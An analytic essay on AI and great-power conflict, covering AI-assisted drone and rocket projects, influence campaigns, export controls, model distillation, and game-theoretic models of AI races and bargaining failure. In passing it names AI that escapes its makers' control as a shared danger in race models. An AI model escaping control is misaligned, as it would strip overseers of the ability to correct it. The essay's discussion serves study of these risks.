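The war in Ukraine has already moved towards using large numbers of cheap machines. Russia has been buying large quantities of less expensive weapons, and drones have partly made up for the aircraft and armoured vehicles it lost, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Most drones still need a pilot and a radio link, which an enemy can jam, though drones that choose their own targets need neither.

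Anthropic found a small freelance team in Russia using Claude to build software for a swarm of such drones. A model on board each drone could choose a target, including a person, and trigger the explosion without human approval. The team trained its target-recognition system on Ukrainian combat footage sorted into friends and enemies. It tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic doesn't claim that the swarm flew in combat.

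In northern Yemen, a group used several copies of Claude as its engineering staff. One wrote guidance software for a rocket, another did research and a third checked the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned within hours to ask Claude why the rocket had failed. It also hoped to build a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 km. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

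The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen and has long received missiles and expertise from Iran. In most proxy wars, a patron like Iran can restrain its client by withholding weapons or engineers. A client with AI engineers would need its patron less and might start fights the patron didn't want. This is an inference from a single failed rocket test, but it matters a great deal for whether small wars draw in great powers.

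### Military spending so far

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, 41% more than a decade earlier after adjusting for inflation. Spending had risen for eleven years in a row. DW's *SIPRI* (2026) reports a warning from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the rise is likely to continue.

The shares of national income tell a less simple story.

| Country | Military spending, 2025 | Share of GDP, 2025 | Share of GDP, 2016 |
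|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| China (estimate) | $336 billion | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Russia (estimate) | $190 billion | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Ukraine (estimate) | $84 billion | 40% | 3.7% |
| World | $2,887 billion | 2.5% | 2.2% |

Ukraine's figure shows what a fight for survival costs. Military spending by the United States and China, the most likely rivals over AI, looks very different. China's military budget grew by 62% over the decade, but its economy grew about as fast, so the share it spent on the military stayed about the same. The American share fell. American military spending dropped by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because the government sharply cut military aid to other countries.

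On these figures, neither country is yet spending as much as constant strife would require. But SIPRI counts military budgets, so its totals would miss most of what companies spend on data centres and their security. A rivalry fought mainly through computing could become very expensive before the expense appeared in defence budgets.

### Influence campaigns

AI has made propaganda almost free to write, but it still has to reach people. Anthropic found a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, often slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Hardly anyone seems to have read the articles. A company in Istanbul sold a system that ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at voters in Malaysia, and Anthropic found no sign that the system's material had spread among real users.

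A Russian operation in the Central African Republic did better because it had a radio station. Its organiser used Claude to write pro-Russian, anti-French stories that sounded like the work of local journalists, and the station broadcast them every day. Anthropic found that, across the campaigns it studied, material reached the most real people when state media distributed it. But Anthropic tends to catch campaigns early, so some of the campaigns that failed might have found an audience later.

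Private conversation could be more effective than fake news. In one case, operators copied a real activist's account and used the copy to talk to his contacts inside Iran. A separate group, which wanted only money, filled dating apps with invented people, and Claude sent about 2.36 million messages on the group's behalf in two weeks. Nobody has shown that a government could change an election or weaken an army's morale this way, but the dating app case shows that the number of conversations is no longer a limit.

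### Coercion through chips, energy and minerals

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for some powerful chips, and officials now review those sales case by case, but it still bars sales of the best ones. China also has power over the supply chain because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. It began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025. It announced much wider controls that October, then suspended those for a year after the American and Chinese presidents met.

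AI raises the stakes of these measures, because a country that believes AI will decide its future strength will see a ban on chips as an attempt to keep it weak for good. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise called Intelligence Rising, in which the players running the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator responded by raising the odds that China would invade Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The organisers wrote that connection into the game, so the exercise shows what they fear rather than how China would behave.

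Energy could become a similar weapon. Russia cut most of its pipeline gas to the European Union in 2022, which raised heating and electricity bills across the continent. Large data centres need power day and night, so a country that imports its energy may also give the supplier leverage over its AI.

Some buyers evade restrictions of this kind. Anthropic caught a purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau using Claude to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong who could supply European equipment, and to write enquiries that hid the real buyer. According to SIPRI, new supply routes have raised Russia's costs without stopping it from spending more on its military each year. AI may help both sides, since customs officers can search trade records with the same tools that smugglers use to hide their activity.

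It's debatable whether export controls count as harm in the sense that constant strife requires. A refusal to sell is by itself only a lost sale, but it becomes coercion when a government uses it to force a concession or cuts off something that a country can't quickly replace. China came closer to coercion in October 2025, when it blocked exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries were running short of ordinary chips.

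### Can companies be parties to strife?

Companies seem unlikely combatants because they are subject to courts and police, their managers can go to prison, and their shareholders would rather make money than fight. Two companies in the same country take their disputes over patents, staff or customers to court.

Lawsuits work less well across borders, because a Californian court's judgment is hard to enforce against a laboratory in Hangzhou. They also fail when nobody can prove who was responsible. Anthropic notes that criminals who steal a company's password for an AI service can use it to run attacks that appear to come from that company. A government may also be unwilling to punish a company that its army depends on, or unable to punish one that commands troops.

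The dispute over copying AI models shows what happens when the law can't be enforced against the companies accused of it. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a better one. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of secretly doing it to Claude through networks of fake accounts. It counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 that it attributes to Alibaba alone. When it closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another group. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

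Anthropic says that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, copied Claude by secretly passing it customers' questions and presenting the answers as Kimi's. When a customer probably linked to the Chinese army used what he thought was Kimi to study surveillance video of a man in Chengdu, Moonshot sent the footage to Anthropic, an American company.

Fraud on this scale is serious, but Anthropic's response was mild. It closed accounts, changed its products to make copying harder, warned other companies and published the names. Although the law had failed, nobody retaliated by breaking into a Chinese data centre, and the dispute stayed well short of strife. Companies in this position are more likely to ask their governments for help than to attack each other, which could turn a commercial dispute into one between states.

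Recent wars have given companies more direct power. Ukraine's forces rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, because he didn't want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Both companies affected how an army could operate by withholding a service, but neither was a party to strife because neither attacked anyone.

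The Wagner Group, a Russian military company, fought in Ukraine and several African countries, and in June 2023 its men marched on Moscow. Two months later its leader died in a plane crash, and the state took over much of what he had built. Wagner's old propaganda branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is believed to have controlled since late 2023, ran a radio campaign in the Central African Republic. Wagner shows that a company can fight, but its history suggests that a strong state won't let such a company stay independent for long.

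Leaders of the big American AI companies have recently discussed restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

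This counts against a future in which these companies fight each other, because rivals preparing for strife don't usually invite inspectors in. But the evidence is modest, because letting in an evaluator doesn't by itself slow anything down, and competitors who agree to hold back products may run into competition law. The companies are also all American, and they could show restraint towards each other while remaining hostile to everyone else. Anthropic published its accusations against the Chinese laboratories in the same month.

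The political scientist Ian Bremmer made the best-known case for treating technology companies as powers in their own right. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), he argued that they exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital world because they build it, run it and decide who may use it. For example, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, companies cut the sitting president off from his online audience. Bremmer expected some companies to act as national champions, others to seek customers everywhere, and a few to follow founders who hoped to outgrow governments.

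The international relations scholar Stephen Walt argued in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that states would remain the dominant actors. A good deal of evidence supports him. Companies keep their servers on some country's territory, and their executives live where police can arrest them. In 2020 the Chinese government halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale days before it was due, and the company's founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from view. In 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow Claude's use in mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

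Bremmer seems right that companies can shape a conflict, and Walt seems right that they rarely start one against a government's will. For now, companies are more likely to be targets in a conflict, suppliers to it or excuses for it than independent fighters. No company today is close to owning both the best AI and machines that could defend the company by force. A company that did could become an independent fighter, because police would have trouble enforcing a court judgment against it.

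### What ordinary people would notice

People far from any front line would notice the cost of conflict before its other effects. Military spending in 2025 was $352 per person worldwide. If every country spent the same share of its income on its military as Russia does, the figure would be about $1,050, not counting what companies spend on security and pass on in their prices.

Their own governments and foreign ones would also watch them more. The Russian-speaking group that rewrote its own malicious software also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. It was looking for Ukrainian officials and drone makers, but it also collected details of other guests' devices and tried to infect their phones. Governments hunting for spies and saboteurs would have a reason to collect the same kind of information, record more camera footage and check people's identities more often.

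Services would fail more often, and people might not learn whether the cause was an attack, an accident or a precaution. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already advises organisations to disconnect old systems that they can't protect, and to be ready to isolate computers that attackers have reached. These precautions are sensible, but they can leave patients and bank customers without a service just as an attack would.

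Trade and travel would shrink unevenly. A car might arrive months late because it lacks a cheap chip, and an engineer might lose a job abroad because the employer's government no longer trusts citizens of her country. Some software would be unavailable in certain countries, as Claude officially is already where Anthropic won't sell it. Daily life could otherwise go on much as before, especially in rich countries far from the proxy wars.

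## The security dilemma and the race to build stronger AI

Governments could bring lasting conflict on their people even if none of them wants it. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. The same fear for their safety can push rivals to build stronger AI faster than any of them thinks wise.

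### How the security dilemma works

Suppose a country fears an attack and buys missiles. Its neighbour can see the missiles but not the fear behind them, so it buys missiles too. The first country's leaders know they meant no harm, so they read the neighbour's purchase as hostility and buy more, which leaves both countries poorer and no safer.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that how severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell the two apart. To judge the advantage, he asked how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack.

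Suppose every weapon works equally well for attack and defence, and each of two neighbouring states responds to every extra dollar the other spends on arms by spending 50 cents more itself. If one spends an extra $1 billion, the other responds with $500 million, the first then adds $250 million, and the responses shrink until the total levels off at $2 billion. If each state instead responds with $1.20 per dollar, every response is bigger than the one before, and the tenth costs about $6.2 billion. But if the neighbour can respond with something plainly useless for attack, such as a line of bunkers, the first state doesn't need to respond and the exchange stops.

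Attack can also have an advantage when the side that strikes first gains a great deal. In a crisis, even a government that would prefer peace may then be too frightened to wait. Combining the two conditions gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack and defence look alike | Observers can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | The most dangerous world: a state that only wants safety has to arm like an aggressor | A peaceful state can show its intentions, but aggression still pays |
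| Defence has the advantage | States alarm one another, but each can be fairly safe without threatening the rest | The safest world: states can protect themselves and frighten nobody |

### Where AI falls

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether AI will favour attack over defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the arguments. Some analysts fear that AI will help attackers invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers a country would use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Others think espionage would soon erase any such advantage.

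The political scientist James Fearon is among those who doubt that AI would let a state disarm a nuclear rival. In an essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a nuclear power could protect its weapons with decoys, random movements and computers cut off from any network, and that an attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. His argument seems strong for nuclear forces, but it doesn't cover hacking or biological weapons. Even if Fearon is right, leaders who wrongly believe that a rival is about to disarm them may still strike first.

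AI does badly on Jervis's other condition, that outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A system that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and an outsider who saw the system would learn little about which use its owner intended. Progress in AI is also harder to observe than missiles in silos, which satellites can count, because it lies in data, code and private computing clusters, and the tests that measure it are often unreliable. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. One of them might even enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

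In the same collection as Fearon, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar and so entangled that inspectors would have to pry into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. If armies agreed to label their weapons honestly, this would address the source of the security dilemma.

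Projects to build superintelligence might be an exception. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a project would need enormous data centres that rivals could easily see, and that no economy would depend on a superintelligence before it existed. They concede that such a project could become easier to hide if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far fewer chips. Even now, the purpose of a huge data centre is harder to see than the building itself, because companies also build them to serve ordinary customers.

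### Two games

Governments may race out of ambition or out of fear, and game theory helps separate these motives. In a two-country game, each country chooses between restraint and racing, which means developing AI faster and less cautiously. The table shows one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

| | The rival restrains itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country restrains itself | 10 | 0 |
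| The country races | 12 or 7 | 4 |

If a country that races alone gets 12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the cheating in RAND's scenario The Corked Bottle. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and each gets 4 instead of the 10 it would get if neither raced. Trust doesn't help, because a country would still race even if it were certain its rival wouldn't.

If the payoff for racing alone is only 7, perhaps because even the winner runs serious risks, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a hare. If the rival restrains itself with probability p, restraint yields 10p on average, and racing yields 7p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 3p. Restraint is better when 10p is greater than 4 + 3p, or p is greater than 4/7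 (about 57%).

More generally, if racing alone is worth T, where T is between 4 and 10, restraint is the better choice only if the country believes its rival will also show restraint with a probability above 4/(14 − T). At T = 9 that threshold is 80%. At T = 10, restraint is no better than racing even if the country is certain of its rival's restraint.

In a stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Suppose a government is 60% sure that its rival will show restraint, which gives restraint an expected value of 6 and racing 5.8. A spy scandal then lowers its confidence to 50%. Restraint is now worth 5 and racing 5.5, so the government starts to race, although neither side's aims have changed. The rival can anticipate this, so it has to worry about the government's beliefs as well as its aims.

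### Which game is the AI race?

Supporters of racing to build AGI often say that if their country doesn't build it, a worse country will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on two online forums, identifies this as prisoner's dilemma reasoning and disputes that the race is one. It contrasts building nuclear weapons, which each side wants to do whatever the other does, with using them, which each side wants to do only if it expects the other to.

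Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, because racing is a bad choice even for the winner. They accept, for the sake of argument, supporters' belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. A rival that believed it was about to lose everything would then have good reason to attack the leading project. A machine able to defeat every army would be a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

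The leader would also struggle to keep its lead. Rivals will keep up if their spies can steal its work, and will have more reason to bomb its data centres if they can't.

In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, a country's payoff is 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone. (If their table lists the row player's payoff first, as is usual, the last two figures are reversed, but only the reading given here fits their argument.) By the method above, restraint is better if the probability that the rival will show restraint is above 1/9, or about 11%. Such a low threshold would make a treaty quite easy to sustain, even with poor inspections. But it follows from payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose rather than from measured ones.

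Another of their examples shows why governments might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers that outcome just as bad. It builds one because 10% is less than 20%. Inspections that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision.

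*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when each game applies. In its model, one of two countries reaches AGI first and gets A, while the other gets B. If both develop AGI at the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than a half. When either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

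Racing alone raises a country's chance of leading by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it, but it also suffers c in damage. If the gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they have the same two stable outcomes as in a stag hunt. For example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.3. The gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12, so the countries can hold back only if they believe that racing does more than 12 points of damage. Once one country races, however, both suffer that damage whatever the other does, so the other has no reason to hold back.

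Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, countries earn ordinary profits from AI. Suppose that c is 5, so racing alone still brings a net gain of 7 if AGI arrives, and that steady development earns 1 point more than racing alone in each round without AGI. If each country must choose a pace and keep to it, mutual restraint holds only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one in eight. In this example, restraint becomes harder as AGI seems closer.

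Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a bleaker result. In a single round, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the competition worse. Cooperation against the spread of AGI can become attractive only when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. So in all these models, the countries' interest in cooperating depends heavily on shared danger, or at least on their belief in it.

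Rendall and colleagues name three such dangers. A country that starts a race may lose it. The race may cause a war, because each side fears a sudden shift of power and has less time to think in a crisis. The winner may lose control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

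The threat of sabotage might even prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, so it wouldn't try. A RAND researcher objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit the other hard enough without nuclear weapons. If the objection is right, rivals could only delay each other through the repeated sabotage described earlier.

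Constant strife also weakens the case that the AI race is a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on a single prize that is worth everything and extremely dangerous to pursue. In a world where nobody can win outright, each new drone or hacking tool brings a modest gain at a modest risk, so each race may be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail. Two powers could therefore keep a treaty against superintelligence while competing for decades over all weaker AI.

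### What racing does to safety

Companies can race too, and they can choose how carefully to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

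A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, lowering safety s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, lowering safety makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so the team chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with µ, because cutting safety does less to improve a team's chance of winning when capability matters more to the outcome.

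Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies the formulas with µ = 2, so dropping every precaution helps a team as much as gaining half the full range of capability.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
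| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will skip precautions because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to skip precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually increase the risk. They can reduce it, however, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skipped precautions.

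The percentages are illustrations, since nobody knows µ or e for real companies. The model also leaves out the possibility that teams could slow down together. It covers what teams know about each other's capability, so it isn't evidence against having inspectors check a rival's precautions without revealing its progress.

Some evidence suggests that competition erodes safety in practice. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, noted in 2025 that outsiders were getting days or weeks to test new AI models, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. These clauses are roughly what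 the model predicts, though a company could include one without ever using it.

### Are the United States and China racing?

The United States and China clearly compete over AI. Whether their governments are racing to superintelligence is much less clear.

American officials often talk as if they are. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

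American policy is less single-minded than these statements. Rendall and colleagues observe that the government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, and that AI research is far less secret than nuclear weapons research was. A government that thought superintelligence was close and would be decisive would be very unlikely to let its rival buy the chips to build it.

Chinese officials talk more about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan, which aims for adoption of AI-powered devices and software agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on it. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that China may be concentrating on spreading AI through its economy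 while the United States concentrates on the most advanced models.

China hasn't given up on leading in AI, however. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. China may also stress adoption partly because it can't buy enough of the best chips, in which case its priorities could change when its supply improves.

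Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people linked to the United States have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from subsidies and light regulation. This is reasonable evidence about China's public behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a secret programme. The data centres for such a programme would be hard to hide, however.

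If the game is a stag hunt, talk of a race could also start one. Every American promise to win makes Chinese leaders think American restraint is less likely, and if they came to think it unlikely enough, their best choice would be to race. American leaders would then have the proof they had lacked that China was racing.

Competition over the use of AI may matter more for constant strife than a race to superintelligence, which has an end, at least in theory. Two countries can keep adding better AI to their armies, factories and spy agencies for as long as AI improves.

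### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. This uncertainty worsens Jervis's security dilemma. In her view, the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962 because neither understood the other's capabilities and limits. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the period of uncertainty.

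Kreps also expects AGI itself to calm relations. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a blockade or sanctions might look to the other side. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on which moves were likely to end in war. She assumes that developers will be fairly open about test results and the computing power they use, and she acknowledges that a government could lose out by opening up while its rival stays secretive.

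Openness is hard to rely on because racing gives each side more reason to hide its progress. Brundage adds that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners. Publishing capabilities could also encourage corner-cutting if Armstrong and colleagues are right that a leader takes more risks when it knows a rival is close behind. Kreps is concerned about war by miscalculation, and Armstrong and colleagues about accidents, so both could be right. Openness might reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of accidents.

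Shortening a dangerous period also helps only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Twenty years with a 1% annual risk of war add up to a risk of about 18%. Ten years at 2% carry about the same risk, and ten years at 3% carry about 26%. Halving the period therefore lowers the total risk only if the annual risk less than doubles. Kreps expects AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so acceleration could save a good deal of time. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, acceleration would save little time.

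Her historical example is also less helpful than it looks. The Korean War, the later Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis all came after both superpowers had tested an atomic bomb, so the arrival of the new weapon didn't end the uncertainty. AGI might not end it either. If AI keeps improving, each new generation will make rivals unsure again who is ahead, and faster development will make this happen more often.

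## Why rivals fail to settle

The security dilemma explains why rivals arm and fear each other, but not why they fail to make a deal. Both sides have good reason to make one, because fighting destroys things they both want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this failure as the central puzzle about war. Whatever division of territory or money a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it at the start.

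Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. They can keep whatever split they agree on, or go to war, which costs each $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to war. More generally, suppose the stake is worth 1, side A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides a and b. Both prefer peace if A's share is between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

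The range of deals that both players prefer to war is as wide as their two costs of war added together, so cheaper wars leave less room for a deal. If war cost each player only $2, both would prefer peace only if each got between $48 and $52. Armies of machines might narrow the range by making war cheaper for governments, though even a narrow range contains some deals.

The argument assumes that leaders suffer from war's damage and don't enjoy taking risks with their countries. Orwell's rulers, who fought wars to keep control of their own people, don't fit the first assumption. When both assumptions hold, Fearon considers three reasons a deal might fail: each side has secrets and a reason to bluff, neither can trust the other's promises, or the thing they want can't be divided.

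### Secrets, bluffs and thrones

If both players in the $100 example are certain they would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. Fearon argues that rational governments with the same information should agree on the odds, so a disagreement like this means each knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

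Suppose a government is dividing a stake of 100 with a rival, and war would cost each side 10. The rival knows whether its chance of winning is 40% or 70%, but the government doesn't. A weak rival will accept 30, while a strong one will fight unless it gets at least 60. If the government offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 30, a weak rival accepts and the government keeps 70, but a strong rival fights and the government gets only 20 on average. The lower offer is better on average if the chance of a strong rival is below 60%, so a sensible government may knowingly risk war. A strong rival can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would say the same.

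AI makes this problem worse when strength depends on secret methods. A state that proves it can break into a rival's power grid also shows the rival what to repair.

Secrets are a less convincing explanation for long conflicts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, each side usually understands the other's strength and resolve quite well. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Better information can even lead to war, as in 1939, when Britain became less willing to make concessions to Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted.

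The 78 wars between states that Powell cites from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. These figures are evidence against decades of open war between AI powers, but they don't cover the sabotage and coercion that would probably make up most of constant strife.

Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes cause many wars. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and two princes couldn't share it. But governments can usually add money or other concessions to a deal, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that even when the stake is indivisible, there are deals that both sides prefer to war. A lottery with the same odds as the war, for example, would give each side the same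 chance of winning without the destruction. But the loser of the draw might fight anyway. This is a commitment problem, in which a side can't make its promise believable because it would later gain by breaking it.

### A promise that will not last

Shifting power is the clearest source of commitment problems. Suppose two rivals have to divide 100 today and 300 in the future. A war today would settle both divisions for good, but each side would lose 10 by fighting. The declining side would win that war with probability 0.5, so war is worth 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190 to it. The rising side can offer all of today's 100 for peace, but assume that it will later concede only what the declining side could then get from war.

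| Declining side's later chance of winning | Most it can get today | What the riser will concede later | Best peaceful total | War today | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 | 210 | 190 | Settle |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 × 300 − 10 = 50 | 150 | 190 | Fight |

In the second case, the riser would be willing to promise more. If it gave up today's 100 and 90 of the future 300, the declining side would get the 190 it expects from war, and the riser would keep 210, more than the 190 it would get by fighting today. But after the shift, the riser could fight for the future stake and expect 0.8 × 300 − 10, or 230, rather than 210, so it would break its promise. The declining side can foresee this, so it fights while it still has an even chance, even though neither side has lied or misjudged anything.

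The assumption about later concessions, which gives the riser everything the two sides save by avoiding a later war, only changes the point at which the declining side chooses to fight. If the declining side got those savings instead, it would receive 70 later rather than 50, and its total of 170 would still be less than 190. It would then fight if its later chance of winning were below about 27%, rather than below 33%.

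Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what both sides would save by not fighting. When the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.2, the value of war to the rising side increases by 40, from 190 to 230, while peace saves the two sides only 20.

Speed matters as well as size. Suppose the future 300 comes in three rounds of 100, and the declining side's chance falls to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.2. In each round before the last, it compares war with 100 now plus the value of waiting:

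- First round: war gives 190, and peace can give up to 210.
- Second round: war gives 110, and peace can give up to 150.
- Third round: war gives 50, and peace can give up to 110.

It settles every time, although it ends up just as weak as when it fought. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein cites a similar result of Fearon's and concludes that sudden jumps in AI's abilities could be especially dangerous. Whether AI's abilities really jump is disputed, since some apparent jumps come from tests that give no credit for partial success.

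A richer future can also make it harder to settle, because the rising side can immediately hand over only today's wealth, which is small compared with what AI might produce later. If the future stake in the original example were 900 instead of 300, the declining side would fight if its later chance fell below 44%.

Some deals shift the balance of power between rivals. Powell gives the Golan Heights as an example, because whoever holds the high ground is stronger in the next dispute over it. Similarly, a government that lets its rival have advanced chips to keep the peace may face a stronger rival the following year.

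The advantage of striking first creates the same difficulty over a much shorter time, because a state that waits gives that advantage to its opponent (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007). In cyberspace, this shift could take minutes.

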